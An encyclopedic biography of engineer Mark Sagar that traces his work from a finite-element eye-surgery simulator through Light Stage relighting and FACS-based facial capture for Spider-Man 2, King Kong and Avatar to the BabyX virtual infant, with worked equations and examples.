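# Mark Sagar: a career from bioengineering and film faces to BabyX and Soul Machines

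## The virtual eye, MIT and the first virtual actors

Mark Sagar is a New Zealand engineer who builds computer models of faces. Film studios used his systems to light and animate digital characters in *Spider-Man 2*, *King Kong* and *Avatar*, and the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences gave him Scientific and Engineering Awards for that work in 2010 and 2011. He also created BabyX, a virtual infant. A simulated brain animates its face in real time.

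Sagar took his doctorate at the University of Auckland in the mid-1990s. According to Computer Graphics World's *Science Meets Art* (2011), he did postdoctoral research at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1996–1997, then was co-director of research and development at Pacific Title/Mirage from 1997 to 2000 and at LifeFX from 2000 to 2001. Both companies were trying to make virtual people. He joined the effects studio Sony Pictures Imageworks in 2002 and Weta Digital in New Zealand in 2004, and later returned to the University of Auckland to direct its Laboratory for Animate Technologies. In 2016 he co-founded Soul Machines, which sold animated "digital people" and went into receivership in February 2026, some time after he left. At the end of 2026 he is at FaiBLE Media, a Palo Alto company that applies AI to storytelling. He launched it with the producer Sharad Devarajan,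 as AnimationXpress reported in *Oscar winner Mark Sagar, Graphic India's Sharad Devarajan launch AI storytelling studio*.

### Finite elements, rendering and motion capture

No simple formula gives the shape of a cornea or a cheek when something presses on it. Engineers get round this with a finite element model: they divide the body into small connected pieces, called elements, which meet at shared points called nodes, and compute how each piece deforms under force. In the simplest case, where nothing is accelerating, the whole problem comes down to one matrix equation,

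$$K\mathbf{d} = \mathbf{f}$$

Here $\mathbf{d}$ lists how far each node moves in each of three directions, $\mathbf{f}$ lists the forces on the nodes, and $K$ contains the stiffness values that relate the two. A model with 1,000 nodes therefore has 3,000 unknowns. Once the computer finds $\mathbf{d}$, it can calculate how much each element has stretched, and from that the stress, which is the internal force per unit of area.

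A fixed $K$ is a fair approximation when a material moves only slightly and stretches in proportion to the load. But soft tissue under a blade moves a long way and tends to stiffen as it stretches, so $K$ depends on $\mathbf{d}$. The computer has to guess a deformation, check whether the forces balance, correct the guess and try again. Engineers call this a nonlinear, large-deformation model, and it takes far more computing time than a linear one.

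Rendering is the separate task of computing a picture from a digital model of shapes, materials and lights. Sagar's doctorate combined finite elements with rendering. He began using motion capture when he moved on to actors. Motion capture records an actor's movement, often by tracking dots on the skin, as data that can drive a digital character.

### An eye for surgeons to operate on

Sagar's doctoral project began with a robot for eye surgery that Ian Hunter, a New Zealander then at McGill University in Montreal and later at MIT, was developing. *A Teleoperated Microsurgical Robot and Associated Virtual Environment for Eye Surgery* (Hunter, Doukoglou and colleagues, 1993), which Sagar co-wrote with seven others, described the prototype, MSR-1. The surgeon wore a helmet that steered a pair of cameras over the operation, and held in each hand a shaft shaped like a microsurgical scalpel. Two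 robot limbs repeated the hand movements on the eye at a scale reduced by up to 100 times. Motors sent the cutting forces back to the surgeon's hands, magnified by up to 100 times, so that the surgeon could feel resistance that would otherwise be too faint to notice. Computers filtered out hand tremor and ran safety checks. Because an optical fibre connected the surgeon's controls to the robot, surgeon and patient could in principle be in different places, and Hunter and his co-workers used MSR-1 to study how delays affect remote surgery.

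Hunter, Jones and colleagues (1995) explained in *Ophthalmic microsurgical robot and surgical simulator* that a surgeon could use the controls to operate on real tissue, on imitation tissue in a mannequin, or on a computer model of the eye, and would feel appropriate forces in all three cases. Sagar's part was the computer model. A contemporary report, NZSM Online's *Eyeing Virtual Reality*, names him as the PhD student building it in Auckland under Gordon Mallinson of the Department of Mechanical Engineering and Peter Hunter, Ian's brother, of the Department of Engineering Science. His PhD was in engineering, but later accounts describe it as either mechanical engineering or bioengineering, probably because his supervisors came from two departments. The University of Auckland's *Dr Mark Sagar* dates the research to the late 1990s, which is too late because he was already a postdoctoral researcher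 at MIT in 1996.

Sagar, Bullivant and colleagues presented the model at SIGGRAPH, the main computer graphics conference, in *A virtual environment and model of the eye for surgical simulation* (1994). The model showed an anatomically detailed eye and the surrounding face, with eyelids that blinked and a pupil that widened and narrowed. A surgeon wearing a head-mounted display could travel inside the eyeball and watch the operation from there. From inside, the tissue under the knife looked like a huge wall.

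Such a model has to keep its looks and its mechanics together. If an artist paints detail onto fixed positions in space, the detail slides through the tissue as soon as the tissue moves. Sagar attached it to the material. Every point inside an element has local coordinates $\boldsymbol\xi$, which say where it sits within that element, and its position in space follows from the nodes:

$$\mathbf{x}(\boldsymbol\xi) = \sum_i N_i(\boldsymbol\xi)\,\mathbf{x}_i$$

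The $\mathbf{x}_i$ are the node positions and the $N_i$ are fixed weighting functions. When the tissue bends, the nodes move and $\boldsymbol\xi$ stays the same. A fleck of colour halfway across an element stays halfway across it when the element stretches to twice its length.

He also modelled anatomy as solid volumes rather than hollow surfaces, so that a surgeon cutting into the model would find something inside. A function assigned a value to every point in the tissue, and the software drew a surface wherever the function reached a chosen value. To carve one shape out of another with a sharp edge, Sagar had the software do the subtraction cell by cell while generating the surface. This was faster than cutting finished surfaces and avoided the smoothing that comes from merging the volumes first. The program also made several versions of each object at different levels of detail, so that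 the simulator could draw simpler ones when time was short.

Sagar's worked example was a cut in radial keratotomy, an operation for short sight that laser surgery has since largely replaced. The surgeon makes deep cuts in the outer cornea, arranged like the spokes of a wheel. Pressure inside the eye pushes the weakened rim outward, the centre flattens, and the eye bends light less. The result depends on how the tissue responds to the knife, which a finite element model computes. In the simulation, the virtual blade applies a load to the cornea, and the model calculates the deformation, the distribution of stress and the force. The graphics are tied to material points in the cornea, so they take on the new shape. Hunter, Jones and colleagues (1995), in *Ophthalmic microsurgical robot and associated virtual environment*, describe the last step, in which the robot's controls transmit the computed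 force to the surgeon's hand. They proposed that the virtual eye could replace the camera pictures for training or enhance them during a real operation.

In 1994, Sagar and his co-authors reported that the images could be rendered fast enough for virtual reality. Sagar told NZSM Online that the challenge was to make the eye look as real as possible while displaying it quickly enough for live work. The speed claim is modest because it covers only graphics. Touch is harder to simulate, since a convincing force display usually needs updating hundreds of times a second or more, while moving pictures need only a few dozen updates. The example also stops at the incision and does not predict how well a patient would see afterwards.

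In his thesis, Sagar also applied the same modelling tools to a finite element model of the heart's ventricles. This produced a realistic beating heart and showed the stresses in it down to the microstructure of the muscle. He then built the outside of a virtual human body to hold the eye and heart, together with models of the skull and torso. Peter Hunter's group already knew how to model organs mathematically. Hunter told the University of Auckland that Sagar added visual realism, which let clinicians make sense of the results.

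### From surgical simulation to "The Jester"

After his thesis, Sagar joined Ian Hunter's laboratory at MIT, where he extended the work from eyes to whole faces. Some businessmen saw it and asked him to apply it to virtual actors. The company they set up in Hollywood produced an early test in which a digital Jim Carrey made complex facial expressions. The test never reached cinemas, but according to Sagar, everyone in Hollywood saw it.

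LifeF/X was originally the name of the company's software and later became the name of a company. "The Jester", a short film that Pacific Title/Mirage showed at SIGGRAPH in 1999, introduced the system to other graphics researchers. In the film, a woman in a jester's costume welcomes the viewer to a synthetic world. According to ACM SIGGRAPH's archive entry for the film, LifeF/X used a finite element model of the face and took its subtle movements from a live performance. The studio used commercial software to add the hat and render the final images. Sagar and Paul Charette, who had also worked on the robot project, directed the system's development. The programmers included Peter Hunter and David Bullivant, who had both co-written the 1994 eye paper.

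In *Reel People*, Robertson (2000) explained how the process worked on the next film, "Young at Heart", with Sagar as her source (the article prints his name as "Mark Savage"). The team started with a generic finite element face that had medical knowledge of bone and skin built in. They measured the actress and reshaped the face to match hers, then recorded her performance and applied the captured motion to the model. The cameras tracked the points they could follow, and the model supplied the rest, such as the folding of an eyelid or the slight shift of skin around the eye. "Anything we can't track is calculated," Sagar told her. In effect, the performance fixed part of $\mathbf{d}$ and the tissue model solved for the rest.

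"The Jester" had the advantage of a fantasy setting. "Young at Heart" was a harder test because it put the digital face in an ordinary dressing room and a live-action scene. It turned a 26-year-old actress into a woman of about 80, using a make-up artist's impression of how she would age. ACM SIGGRAPH's festival description, *Young at Heart* (2000), calls it the first convincingly realistic computer-generated face in extreme close-up and in a standard dramatic setting. Robertson was a little less enthusiastic and thought it good enough to fool some of the audience most of the time.

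Paul Debevec, a graphics researcher who specialised in lighting, saw Sagar's films at a conference. He told MIT Technology Review's *The New Face of Hollywood* (2005) that they had persuaded him a photoreal digital face would arrive within five years. According to the same article, J. P. Lewis's group at the University of Southern California spent a year on its own digital faces and could not fool volunteers for even a quarter of a second. Debevec and Sagar began to work together, and their collaboration contributed to the Light Stage, a device for photographing a face under many known lights.

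In both films, the digital face was a double of the performer, so each captured point had an exact counterpart on the model that could follow the recorded path. The method had trouble with retargeting, the animators' term for transferring movement to a face with different proportions. Sagar gave Computer Graphics World the example of a gorilla, whose eyebrow travels in an arc around the bone, while a human's rises in a roughly straight line. Scaling the human data to fit the larger face still produces a straight line, and Sagar knew of no easy mathematical way to turn it into an arc of the right size. Capturing more points would only have described the wrong movement more precisely. The problem later led him to FACS, a system that describes expressions as combinations of muscle actions.

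### LifeFX and the talking e-mail

LifeFX made "Young at Heart" to persuade effects studios to adopt its software. By October 2000 it planned instead to put talking heads on the Internet. Its first product, Facemail, came out that December. The user typed a message and chose a face, which read the message aloud in a synthetic voice. Typed symbols such as a smiley triggered one of seven expressions.

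Auckland supplied much of the underlying software. Adam Gifford reported in the *New Zealand Herald* that LifeFX held an exclusive, perpetual licence to use it for communications and entertainment, and was paying for one university scientist to work on it full time and two more part time. Sagar, the vice-president of research and development, was already considering uses beyond e-mail. He told IT World Canada that linking the faces to artificial intelligence could produce "a HAL-like creature", after the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to staff call centres and help desks. He put the cost of an average customer service call at US$25 to US$33. Soul Machines made a very similar pitch about sixteen years later.

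The downloadable version was much less realistic than the films because LifeFX had simplified the software for slow connections. *In Your Face Email* (2001) described the expressions as jarring at best and the voice as a mechanical monotone, and reported that the 7 MB player took about 20 minutes to download over a home line. Making a new face took several days of motion capture, though LifeFX promised to automate the process within a year so that customers could turn their own photographs into talking stand-ins.

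LifeFX was running out of money before any of this could earn revenue. Associated Press' *LifeFX, Kodak Put Faces on Net Mail* (2001) reported in February that the company's shares had fallen from $32 to $3.75 in eleven months and that it expected no revenue until the last quarter of the year. Kodak had agreed to help with marketing, and in September LifeFX (2001) announced that every Kodak Picture CD would carry the Facemail player. By May 2002 the shares had moved from Nasdaq to the over-the-counter market, and LifeFX (2002) was offering web designers a software bundle for $1,995. The company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy protection on June 3, 2002, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Making Findings and Revoking Registrations by Default as to Ten Respondents* (2010), which revoked the registration of its shares.

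The University of Auckland blames the dot-com crash for LifeFX's failure, and the company's share price supports that explanation up to a point. But when the crash came, LifeFX was also giving away its only product, which showed little of what had impressed people in "The Jester". Sagar's job there ended in 2001, and he was looking for work when Sony Pictures Imageworks hired him for his knowledge of faces.

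## Lighting and animating faces for film

A digital actor has to match the lighting of every shot, and skin makes that difficult. Some of the light that hits a face bounces straight off the oily surface as a highlight. The rest enters the skin, scatters among the layers beneath and comes out tinted. The usual method was to wrap a photograph of the actor around a digital model, but the photograph already contained the studio's lighting, so the face looked wrong in any other light. Sagar had this problem on "Young at Heart", the LifeFX film that aged a young actress to 80. According to SIAM's *CSE 2011* (2011), he told a conference of applied mathematicians that year that this was why he contacted Paul Debevec. He admired a short film in which Debevec had rendered St Peter's Basilica.

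### Relighting by adding photographs

*Acquiring the Reflectance Field of a Human Face* (Debevec, Hawkins and colleagues, 2000) described the first Light Stage, a device for measuring a face under many lights instead of modelling its skin. Sagar was the only one of the six authors from outside the University of California at Berkeley. A volunteer sat in a chair with a headrest while a spotlight on a rotating arm circled the head about 25 times a minute, moving down a step with each turn. The team moved the light by hand, using cords. Two video cameras filmed the face from the left and right. After slightly over a minute, each had recorded 2,048 pictures, with the light at 64 positions around the head at each of 32 heights.

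Light adds. If two lamps shine on a face, the picture is the sum of the pictures that each lamp would give alone, and a lamp twice as bright contributes twice as much. A computer can therefore make a new image $I$ from the photographs $I_i$ by choosing a weight $w_i$ for each light:

$$I = \sum_i w_i I_i$$

Take one pixel on the cheek and three lights. Suppose the pixel has a brightness of 80 when only the left light is on, 50 with only the front light and 10 with only the right one, because the nose shades it. For a scene with the left light at half strength, the front light unchanged and the right light doubled, the new brightness is

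$$0.5 \times 80 + 1 \times 50 + 2 \times 10 = 110$$

The computer repeats this for every pixel, separately for red, green and blue. A sunset on the left would get a large weight in red and a small one in blue.

The weights for the 2,048 photographs can come from the light in a real place. Someone records a panorama of the light arriving from every direction at the spot where the actor will appear to stand. The computer divides it into 2,048 patches and weights each photograph by the colour, brightness and size of the matching patch. The patches vary in size because the lamp positions are closer together near the top and bottom of the sphere. The panorama must capture both the sun and deep shade without clipping either. Debevec won another Academy award in April 2026 for promoting this kind of lighting, according to fxguide's *Sci-Tech Oscars announced*.

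The method is attractive because nobody has to write equations for an ear that glows when lit from behind, or for light bouncing from the nose to the cheek. The photographs already contain those effects, and adding the photographs together preserves them. Debevec's team used the same principle for the light that clothes reflect onto the chin. They filmed the volunteer once in white cloth and once in black, and subtracted one result from the other. This left only the light from the clothing, which they could tint to suit any costume.

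But the sum works only for a still face seen from the original camera position. Highlights slide across the skin when the viewer moves, so for a new viewpoint the team had to separate them from the light that had passed through the skin. They used colour to do this, since a highlight keeps the colour of the lamp. They then used a model of skin reflection to work out where the highlights should fall, and projected the result onto a 3D scan. On the computers of the time, each new view took several minutes. The method also could not properly reproduce a face in dappled light, because every lamp had lit the whole head. Debevec and his co-authors left animation to future work.

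### Doctor Octopus

Sony Pictures Imageworks hired Sagar to make this technique usable in film. *Spider-Man 2* needed digital versions of Tobey Maguire and of Alfred Molina, who played the villain Doctor Octopus, and their faces had to look convincing in close-ups. Sagar wrote in *Reflectance Field Rendering of Human Faces for “Spider-Man 2”* (2004) that the technique looked promising but no production had tested it. The actors sat in Light Stage 2.0 at the University of Southern California while four film cameras, synchronized with strobe lights, each took 480 frames.

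Recording every expression this way would have produced an enormous amount of data, and the studio had very little time with the actors, so Sagar used only recordings of their neutral faces and a set with their teeth bared. When the digital face moved, the software calculated which way each patch of skin pointed and which lights could still reach it, then changed the patch's stored response to match. If a smile turned part of the cheek to the left, for example, that part responded to the lamps as a left-facing surface would. Sagar called this a first-order approximation. It ignored changes in the light that one part of the face reflects onto another, and changes in skin colour as a grimace squeezes blood out of the skin.

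Because there were so few lamp positions, the highlight on a moving eye would have jumped from one position to the next. Sagar therefore recovered the shape of the cornea from the photographs and rendered its highlights conventionally. Other repairs were needed because both actors had arrived with the wrong haircuts and the cameras had missed parts of their ears. Each repair had to work across all 480 frames from a camera. In his sketch, Sagar credits eight colleagues at Imageworks as well as Debevec and Tim Hawkins. In a retrospective interview with the film's effects supervisor, Scott Stokdyk, befores & afters (2021) singled out John Monos and Remington Scott alongside Sagar.

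The system worked with Imageworks' existing lighting tools, so artists could combine these faces with ordinary computer graphics and light them together. It still needed a way to control how the faces moved.

### From skin points to muscle actions

In the early 2000s, studios mostly used each captured point to pull on a patch of digital skin. If the cameras misjudged a marker's position by a millimetre, the skin twitched by the same amount. Editing was a worse problem because the recording contained only about a hundred moving points. If a director wanted the jaw to open a little wider, an animator would have had to move many of them together. Even perfect data could not make a human brow movement follow the curve of a gorilla's brow.

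Sagar began to ask what information a face conveys, and took his answer from psychology. Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen had developed the Facial Action Coding System (FACS) in the 1970s so that researchers could describe expressions consistently. It divides facial movement into "action units", such as raising the inner brow or pulling up the corner of the lips, each produced by a muscle or group of muscles. A trained observer scores which units are active and how strongly. While at MIT, Sagar had seen attempts to compute these scores from video, but they were no use for film. He told Computer Graphics World that in mid-2002 he built a system that calculated the scores from motion-capture data.

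First the actor performs the actions one at a time, and the computer records how far each one moves every marker. For each frame of the real performance, it then looks for the mixture of actions that best explains where the markers are. The textbook version of this is a least-squares problem:

$$\min_{\mathbf a}\ \lVert \mathbf m - \mathbf m_0 - B\mathbf a \rVert^2$$

Here $\mathbf m$ lists the marker positions in the current frame, with head movement removed, and $\mathbf m_0$ lists their positions when the face is relaxed. Each column of $B$ contains the marker movements for one action at full strength. The unknown $\mathbf a$ lists the strength of each action.

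Suppose three markers sit on the inner, middle and outer brow, and only their upward movement matters. At full strength, raising the inner brow lifts them by 4, 2 and 0 mm, and raising the outer brow lifts them by 0, 2 and 4 mm. In one frame, the cameras record rises of 3.1, 1.8 and 1.1 mm:

$$B=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\2&2\\0&4\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathbf m-\mathbf m_0=\begin{pmatrix}3.1\\1.8\\1.1\end{pmatrix}$$

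The best fit is 0.75 for the inner brow and 0.25 for the outer. Together these predict rises of 3, 2 and 1 mm. No mixture of the two actions can produce the leftover wobble of a tenth or two of a millimetre, so it disappears. (Noise that happens to look like a real expression still gets through.)

The strengths now drive the gorilla's own controls. For example, if its inner-brow control slides the skin up to 40° around a ridge with a radius of 20 mm, a strength of 0.75 gives 30°, which lifts the brow 10 mm and moves it back 2.7 mm along the bone. Stretching the human movement to the same height would have left the brow hovering in front of the skull. If the director wants a weaker expression, an animator can lower the brow's strength from 0.75 to 0.5 without changing the mouth.

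The production code is not public, and it certainly did more than this. Sagar told Computer Graphics World that he needed "certain math tricks" to make the calculation work. A known difficulty is that two similar actions can cancel each other with large positive and negative strengths, producing a sum that fits the actor well but looks dreadful on another face. *Performance-Driven Facial Animation* (2006), by Pighin, Lewis and colleagues, includes a survey of retargeting that describes how Erika Chuang and Chris Bregler got better results by forbidding negative strengths, though the fit to the actor was slightly worse. A patent application at the Canadian Intellectual Property Office (2007) outlines a method close to the textbook form. A weighted combination of calibration poses approximates the captured pose, the weights drive the digital face, and a user's adjustments recalibrate the system.

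### Monster House and King Kong

Demian Gordon, who supervised motion capture at Imageworks, let Sagar test the idea for the animated film *Monster House*, and the studio then used it in production. fxguide's *fxpodcast* describes this as the first film production to use FACS to capture performances and map them onto a different face, but *Monster House* came out in July 2006, after *King Kong*.

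Parag Havaldar of Imageworks described the finished pipeline in the course notes by Pighin and colleagues. Two hundred infrared cameras surrounded a stage 20 feet square and recorded the faces and bodies of up to six actors at once. Each actor wore 80 facial markers. When a hand or another actor blocked some of the markers, the software had to estimate their positions. No one could place the markers in exactly the same spots every morning, so actors began and ended each take with a relaxed face, which the team compared with a reference pose.

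The best mathematical fit could still look wrong. In one shot, the character's lips failed to close when the actor began the word "please". Animators would correct the strengths in perhaps five to ten frames out of many thousands, and the software used their corrections to adjust the calibration poses, which improved the other frames too. Havaldar's acknowledgements list more than twenty people, including Sagar, who is one of three under software.

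By then Sagar had gone home to New Zealand, where Weta Digital was starting on *King Kong* and planned to animate the gorilla by hand. Joe Letteri, the senior visual effects supervisor, was willing to consider an alternative. Sagar worked with Andy Serkis, the actor who played Kong, and they had to produce about 40,000 frames of test animation, nearly 28 minutes at 24 frames a second, before the director, Peter Jackson, agreed.

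Serkis had studied how gorillas behave and copied their expressions as closely as he could. Human and gorilla muscles are similar enough, especially in the upper face, for Sagar to map most of them one to one. The mouth was harder, because a gorilla can make shapes that a human cannot. *Facial performance capture and expressive translation for King Kong* (2006) describes how Sagar extended FACS with gorilla expressions and assigned particular human mouth positions to them. When Serkis made one of these mouth shapes, Kong made the corresponding gorilla expression. The translation was therefore partly a matter of convention, and it depended on someone choosing sensible pairs.

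The system also worked out where Serkis was looking without tracking his pupils. The cornea bulges, so it moves the eyelids as the eye turns. Expressions move the eyelids too, so the software had to solve for gaze and expression together. Sagar reported that this captured even saccades, the very quick eye movements that animators find hard to reproduce by hand. The output was a set of curves, one for each muscle group or gorilla expression, so animators could close the jaw or calm the brow without changing anything else. Sagar names only one contributor, Rudy Grossman of Weta.

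### Avatar and the FACETS rewrite

For *King Kong*, Serkis recorded his face away from the set, much as an actor re-records dialogue. For *Avatar*, James Cameron wanted the cast to perform together, each wearing a helmet with a small camera pointed at the face. A single camera doesn't measure depth directly, but Sagar tested the approach with Gollum from *The Lord of the Rings* as the target character and found that one camera was enough. A face can only move in certain ways, so if the marks around the mouth bunch up as they do in a pout, the system can push the 3D model's lips forward even though the camera never measured that movement.

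Each actor had two computers. One tracked the marks in the video, and the other solved for the muscle actions and sent them to a central server. Cameron could look through a virtual camera and see the blue-skinned Na'vi changing expression as the actors performed. This live version was a guide for directing, and Weta processed the video again, more slowly and accurately, for the final shots.

The helmets made fitting harder. In fxguide's *Weta Digital’s FACETS honoured at the Sci-tech Awards* (2017), the Weta engineer Luca Fascione said that Serkis had worn 119 markers for *King Kong*, which gave several hundred measurements for about 50 controls. The *Avatar* actors had 50 to 60 painted marks and only about two measurements per control, so there was much less data to average out errors. The video was poor, the marks often fell into shadow, and stunts knocked the cameras out of position.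 The crew also had to prepare six or eight actors each morning.

Weta therefore rewrote much of the *King Kong* system as FACETS. Fascione built its solver, J.P. Lewis worked on tracking and on removing noise without losing small, quick movements, and Iain Matthews brought face-tracking research from Carnegie Mellon University. The three won a Scientific and Engineering Award for it in February 2017. It is unclear exactly how much of *Avatar*'s final facial animation came from Sagar's software. The podcast notes at fxguide describe the film's live solver as a real-time version of his *King Kong* system, while the 2017 article concentrates on what the others replaced, though it credits Sagar with pioneering FACS for virtual characters. The article's interviewees gave much of the credit for *Avatar* to Shane Cooper, who wrote the first real-time tracker, and Dejan Momcilovic, who ran the facial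 cameras on set.

FACETS also dealt with a weakness in the equation, which adds actions together even though people raise an eyebrow differently when they are smirking. Fascione let artists take a frame that the solver had handled badly, add it as a new basic expression (in effect, another column of $B$) and decide what the character should do in response. The solver could then use the new expression in every later shot. Another tool reduced the captured curves to a few key poses and stored the fine detail separately, so that animators could edit a performance much as if they had made it by hand.

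Artists still had plenty to do. Most at Weta preferred a tracker that needed their help on every shot to a slower one that ran almost automatically, because they could see the results sooner. Someone also had to decide how a human sneer should look on a face with different bones, because a purely automatic transfer tended to look creepy. Sagar told the 2011 conference that realistic animation remained labour-intensive. Every performance also still began with an actor, a dependence he later tried to remove with BabyX.

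### Two Academy awards

Sagar received his first Scientific and Engineering Award on 20 February 2010, jointly with Debevec, Hawkins and Monos. According to the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *The 82nd Scientific & Technical Awards*, the award recognised their work on the Light Stage and on software that used photographs of a face to relight digital characters in films. He received his second alone in 2011, "for his early and continuing development of influential facial motion retargeting solutions", according to the Academy's *The 83rd Scientific & Technical Awards*. That page dates the ceremony to 7 January, but the press release in fxguide's *2010 Scientific and Technical Academy Award Winners announced* (2011) gives 12 February.

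The Scientific and Engineering Award is the middle of three classes, above the Technical Achievement Award and below the Academy Award of Merit. The Academy's *How To Apply* reserves it for work that shows a high level of engineering and is crucial to the progress of film-making. The Award of Merit comes with an Oscar statuette, while Sagar's two awards were plaques.

Neither citation for Sagar's Academy awards names a film, though some accounts call the awards Oscars for *Avatar*. The mistake is easy to make because the film had opened in December 2009 and Sony's *Academy Award® Honors Developers of USC ICT's Light Stage Technologies* (2010) mentioned it in the headline. The Academy gives these awards for methods with a proven record across productions, and Sagar's record went back to *Spider-Man 2* and *King Kong*. Under its current rules, the Academy does not guarantee that the people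 named on an award were responsible for the whole achievement.

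## BabyX and the Laboratory for Animate Technologies

In Sagar's film work, an actor supplied the reason for each expression, but Sagar now wanted the computer to supply it. He told Jake Lee in *An Interview with Dr. Mark Sagar* that animators imagine a character's motivation in their own heads, whereas a character with its own motivation would be completely autonomous. He said "you pretty much have to create a brain" to drive a face that way.

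He pursued the idea at the Auckland Bioengineering Institute, where he set up the Laboratory for Animate Technologies. Work on its main software began in about 2011, and the first version of BabyX followed in 2013. Sagar told Lee that he chose an infant because it was effectively a blank slate. BabyX was only partly a blank slate, since the team built in crying and other reflexes from the start.

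Autonomous animation, in which a computer works out a character's behaviour live from an internal model, predates BabyX. In the 1990s, Demetri Terzopoulos animated fish with simplified brains, and Bruce Blumberg built Silas, a virtual dog that reacted to people. Sagar, Seymour and Henderson argued in *Creating Connection with Autonomous Facial Animation* (2016) that later virtual humans still felt robotic, probably because few researchers had worked on the small, quick movements of the face. Mike Seymour also writes for fxguide, and Annette Henderson, a developmental psychologist at Auckland, later ran experiments with BabyX.

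### Brain Language

Neuroscientists disagree about how most parts of the brain work, and they model them at different scales. One model may describe the electrical spikes of a single neuron and another the average activity of a whole region. Sagar's team didn't want to commit to one theory, so they wrote Brain Language, software that could connect many kinds of model and let them replace any part later. Sagar and six colleagues introduced the approach in *A neurobehavioural framework for autonomous animation of virtual human faces* (2014), and Sagar, Robertson and colleagues described the software in *BL* (2015).

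Brain Language is a library of modules that update in small time steps, with connectors that pass values between them. One of the simplest modules is a leaky integrator, a unit that builds up activity while it receives input and loses it when the input stops. A textbook version is

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + k\,(I_t - v_t)$$

Here $v_t$ is the unit's activity at step $t$, $I_t$ is its input, and $k$ sets how quickly the unit responds. With $k = 0.1$ and a steady input of 1, the activity rises from 0 to 0.10, then 0.19, then 0.27, and approaches 1.

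In BabyX, stress lowers the threshold of a simulated brainstem circuit, which then produces the pattern of muscle movements for crying. The unit can illustrate this roughly, with invented numbers. If it sets off crying when its activity passes 0.5, crying starts at the seventh step, but lowering the threshold to 0.25 makes crying start at the third.

Any value in the network can also control any part of the animation. The simulated dopamine level, for example, affects how BabyX learns and moves, how often it blinks and how wide its pupils are. In Brain Language these change together because they share a cause, so an animator doesn't have to write a separate rule for each and keep them consistent by hand. During a session, the researcher can watch a single neuron on a scope, or change the dopamine level and see how the face changes.

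### One exchange, step by step

A demonstration in which BabyX learned to copy a facial expression best shows how the parts work together. Sending the user's expression straight to BabyX's face would have given the same result, but Sagar, Seymour and Henderson wanted the copying to develop from simpler mechanisms, because scientists still argue about how babies match a face they see to a movement they can only feel.

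BabyX receives input from an ordinary webcam and microphone. Sights and sounds activate models of two midbrain structures, the superior and inferior colliculus, where they compete to move BabyX's eyes. The software then treats the part of the camera image where the eyes are pointing as the fovea, the small area of the retina that sees fine detail. BabyX can learn from the caregiver's face only while attending to it.

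Meanwhile, spontaneous activity in the network makes the face move at random, much as a baby babbles before it can talk. BabyX might pucker its mouth. If the caregiver puckers back, the camera picks up the response a moment later, and the network strengthens the connection between the movement and the sight that followed it. A common rule for this kind of learning is

$$\Delta w = \eta\, D\, x\, y$$

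The connection has strength $w$ and grows by $\Delta w$ with each repetition. The caregiver's expression produces activity $x$, and $y$ is a fading trace of the activity that moved BabyX's own mouth. $D$ is the dopamine level, and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. If $\eta$ is 0.1 and $x$, $y$ and $D$ are all 1, one repetition adds 0.1 to the connection's strength. If praise triples the dopamine level, the repetition adds 0.3 instead.

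After enough repetitions, just seeing the caregiver pucker makes BabyX pucker too. The caregiver may smile and praise BabyX, which releases more virtual dopamine and activates the emotional circuits that produce a smile.

The signals for the learned pucker and the smile travel by different routes in BabyX. Sagar and his co-authors based this on the medical observation that some stroke patients cannot smile evenly when asked but smile normally at a joke. As in people, both routes end at the facial nucleus, a group of brainstem neurons that controls the muscles of the face. BabyX's facial nucleus outputs a list of muscle strengths, much like the one Sagar's film software had to recover from the dots on Andy Serkis's face.

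The team again used finite elements, this time to turn muscle strengths into a face. They used MRI scans to build a model of the fat, muscle and connective tissue under the skin, then simulated each muscle alone and in combination with others. Brain Language blends these stored results as BabyX moves, so the full tissue calculation doesn't have to run live. The graphics software renders the new expression, the caregiver reacts to it, and the cycle repeats.

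The team also connected the learned expressions back to the emotional circuits, so that copying a smile could make BabyX "happier". They suggested that this might be a basis for "virtual empathy". That is a strong term for a link between two networks, but the link follows a hypothesis, going back to Darwin, that making an expression can influence how a person feels.

BabyX learned to play the video game *Pong* by the same method. The team connected its motor neurons to the bat and overlaid the game on the camera image. Random movements sometimes hit the ball, and the resulting reward strengthened the link between the ball's path and the movement that had hit the ball. BabyX began to move the bat to where the ball was going. A user could speed up the learning with encouragement. The team presented this as a demonstration, without scores or a comparison with other learning methods.

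### How much of it was neuroscience?

Sagar and his co-authors called BabyX a "large functioning sketch". Its models covered many parts of the nervous system, but in little detail. The part that chose between actions followed a theory of the basal ganglia by Peter Redgrave and colleagues, and much of the emotional system followed Jaak Panksepp's work on mammals.

By 2021, BabyX represented a child of about 18 months and had six basic emotional circuits: interest, joy, fear, anger, distress and startle. Activity in these circuits changed the levels of eight simulated chemicals. Fear and anger, for instance, released cortisol, which raised the heart and breathing rates, and norepinephrine, which made movements jerkier. Because the circuits also suppressed one another, a small change in their balance could produce a sudden change in behaviour. A frightened BabyX that was slowly getting angrier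 might switch abruptly from fear to anger, as real toddlers do.

BabyX's more complicated emotions combined these states with memory. It stored sequences of events, giving more weight to surprising or emotional ones, and used them to predict what would happen next. The developers represented confusion as distress together with low confidence about something, such as the next event, and nostalgia as joy while recalling the past. These definitions are reasonable, but a psychologist could easily choose different ones, and BabyX's behaviour would look plausible either way.

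Other parts were meant to make the simulation convincing or practical. Artists worked in great detail on the eyelashes and eyelid shape. The voice used sounds recorded from a real child, and the developers matched lip shapes to speech sounds in advance. In the 2016 version, "touch" came from a keyboard or touchscreen. The team also placed BabyX's working circuits at the correct positions inside a 3D brain, where they lit up as BabyX reacted. This helps researchers follow what the program is doing but doesn't make the circuits more accurate.

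Turning up BabyX's oxytocin increases its eye contact and changes its mood, according to the University of Auckland's *Researcher recognised for developing the empathic side of Artificial Intelligence*. This "oxytocin" is a variable, named after the hormone, that the developers connected to those behaviours. The effect therefore shows that the program works as they intended, but it is not new evidence about the hormone itself.

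### From demonstrations to experiments

Sagar showed BabyX to graphics professionals at SIGGRAPH in 2015, though the university's later publicity says it was unveiled in 2017. When he offered to demonstrate its response to pain, the audience reacted as if he were about to hurt a baby, then laughed with relief. He laughed too, and BabyX became "happier" when it registered the sound. Sagar, Seymour and Henderson reported that people repeatedly reacted this way, even though nobody seemed to believe the baby was real.

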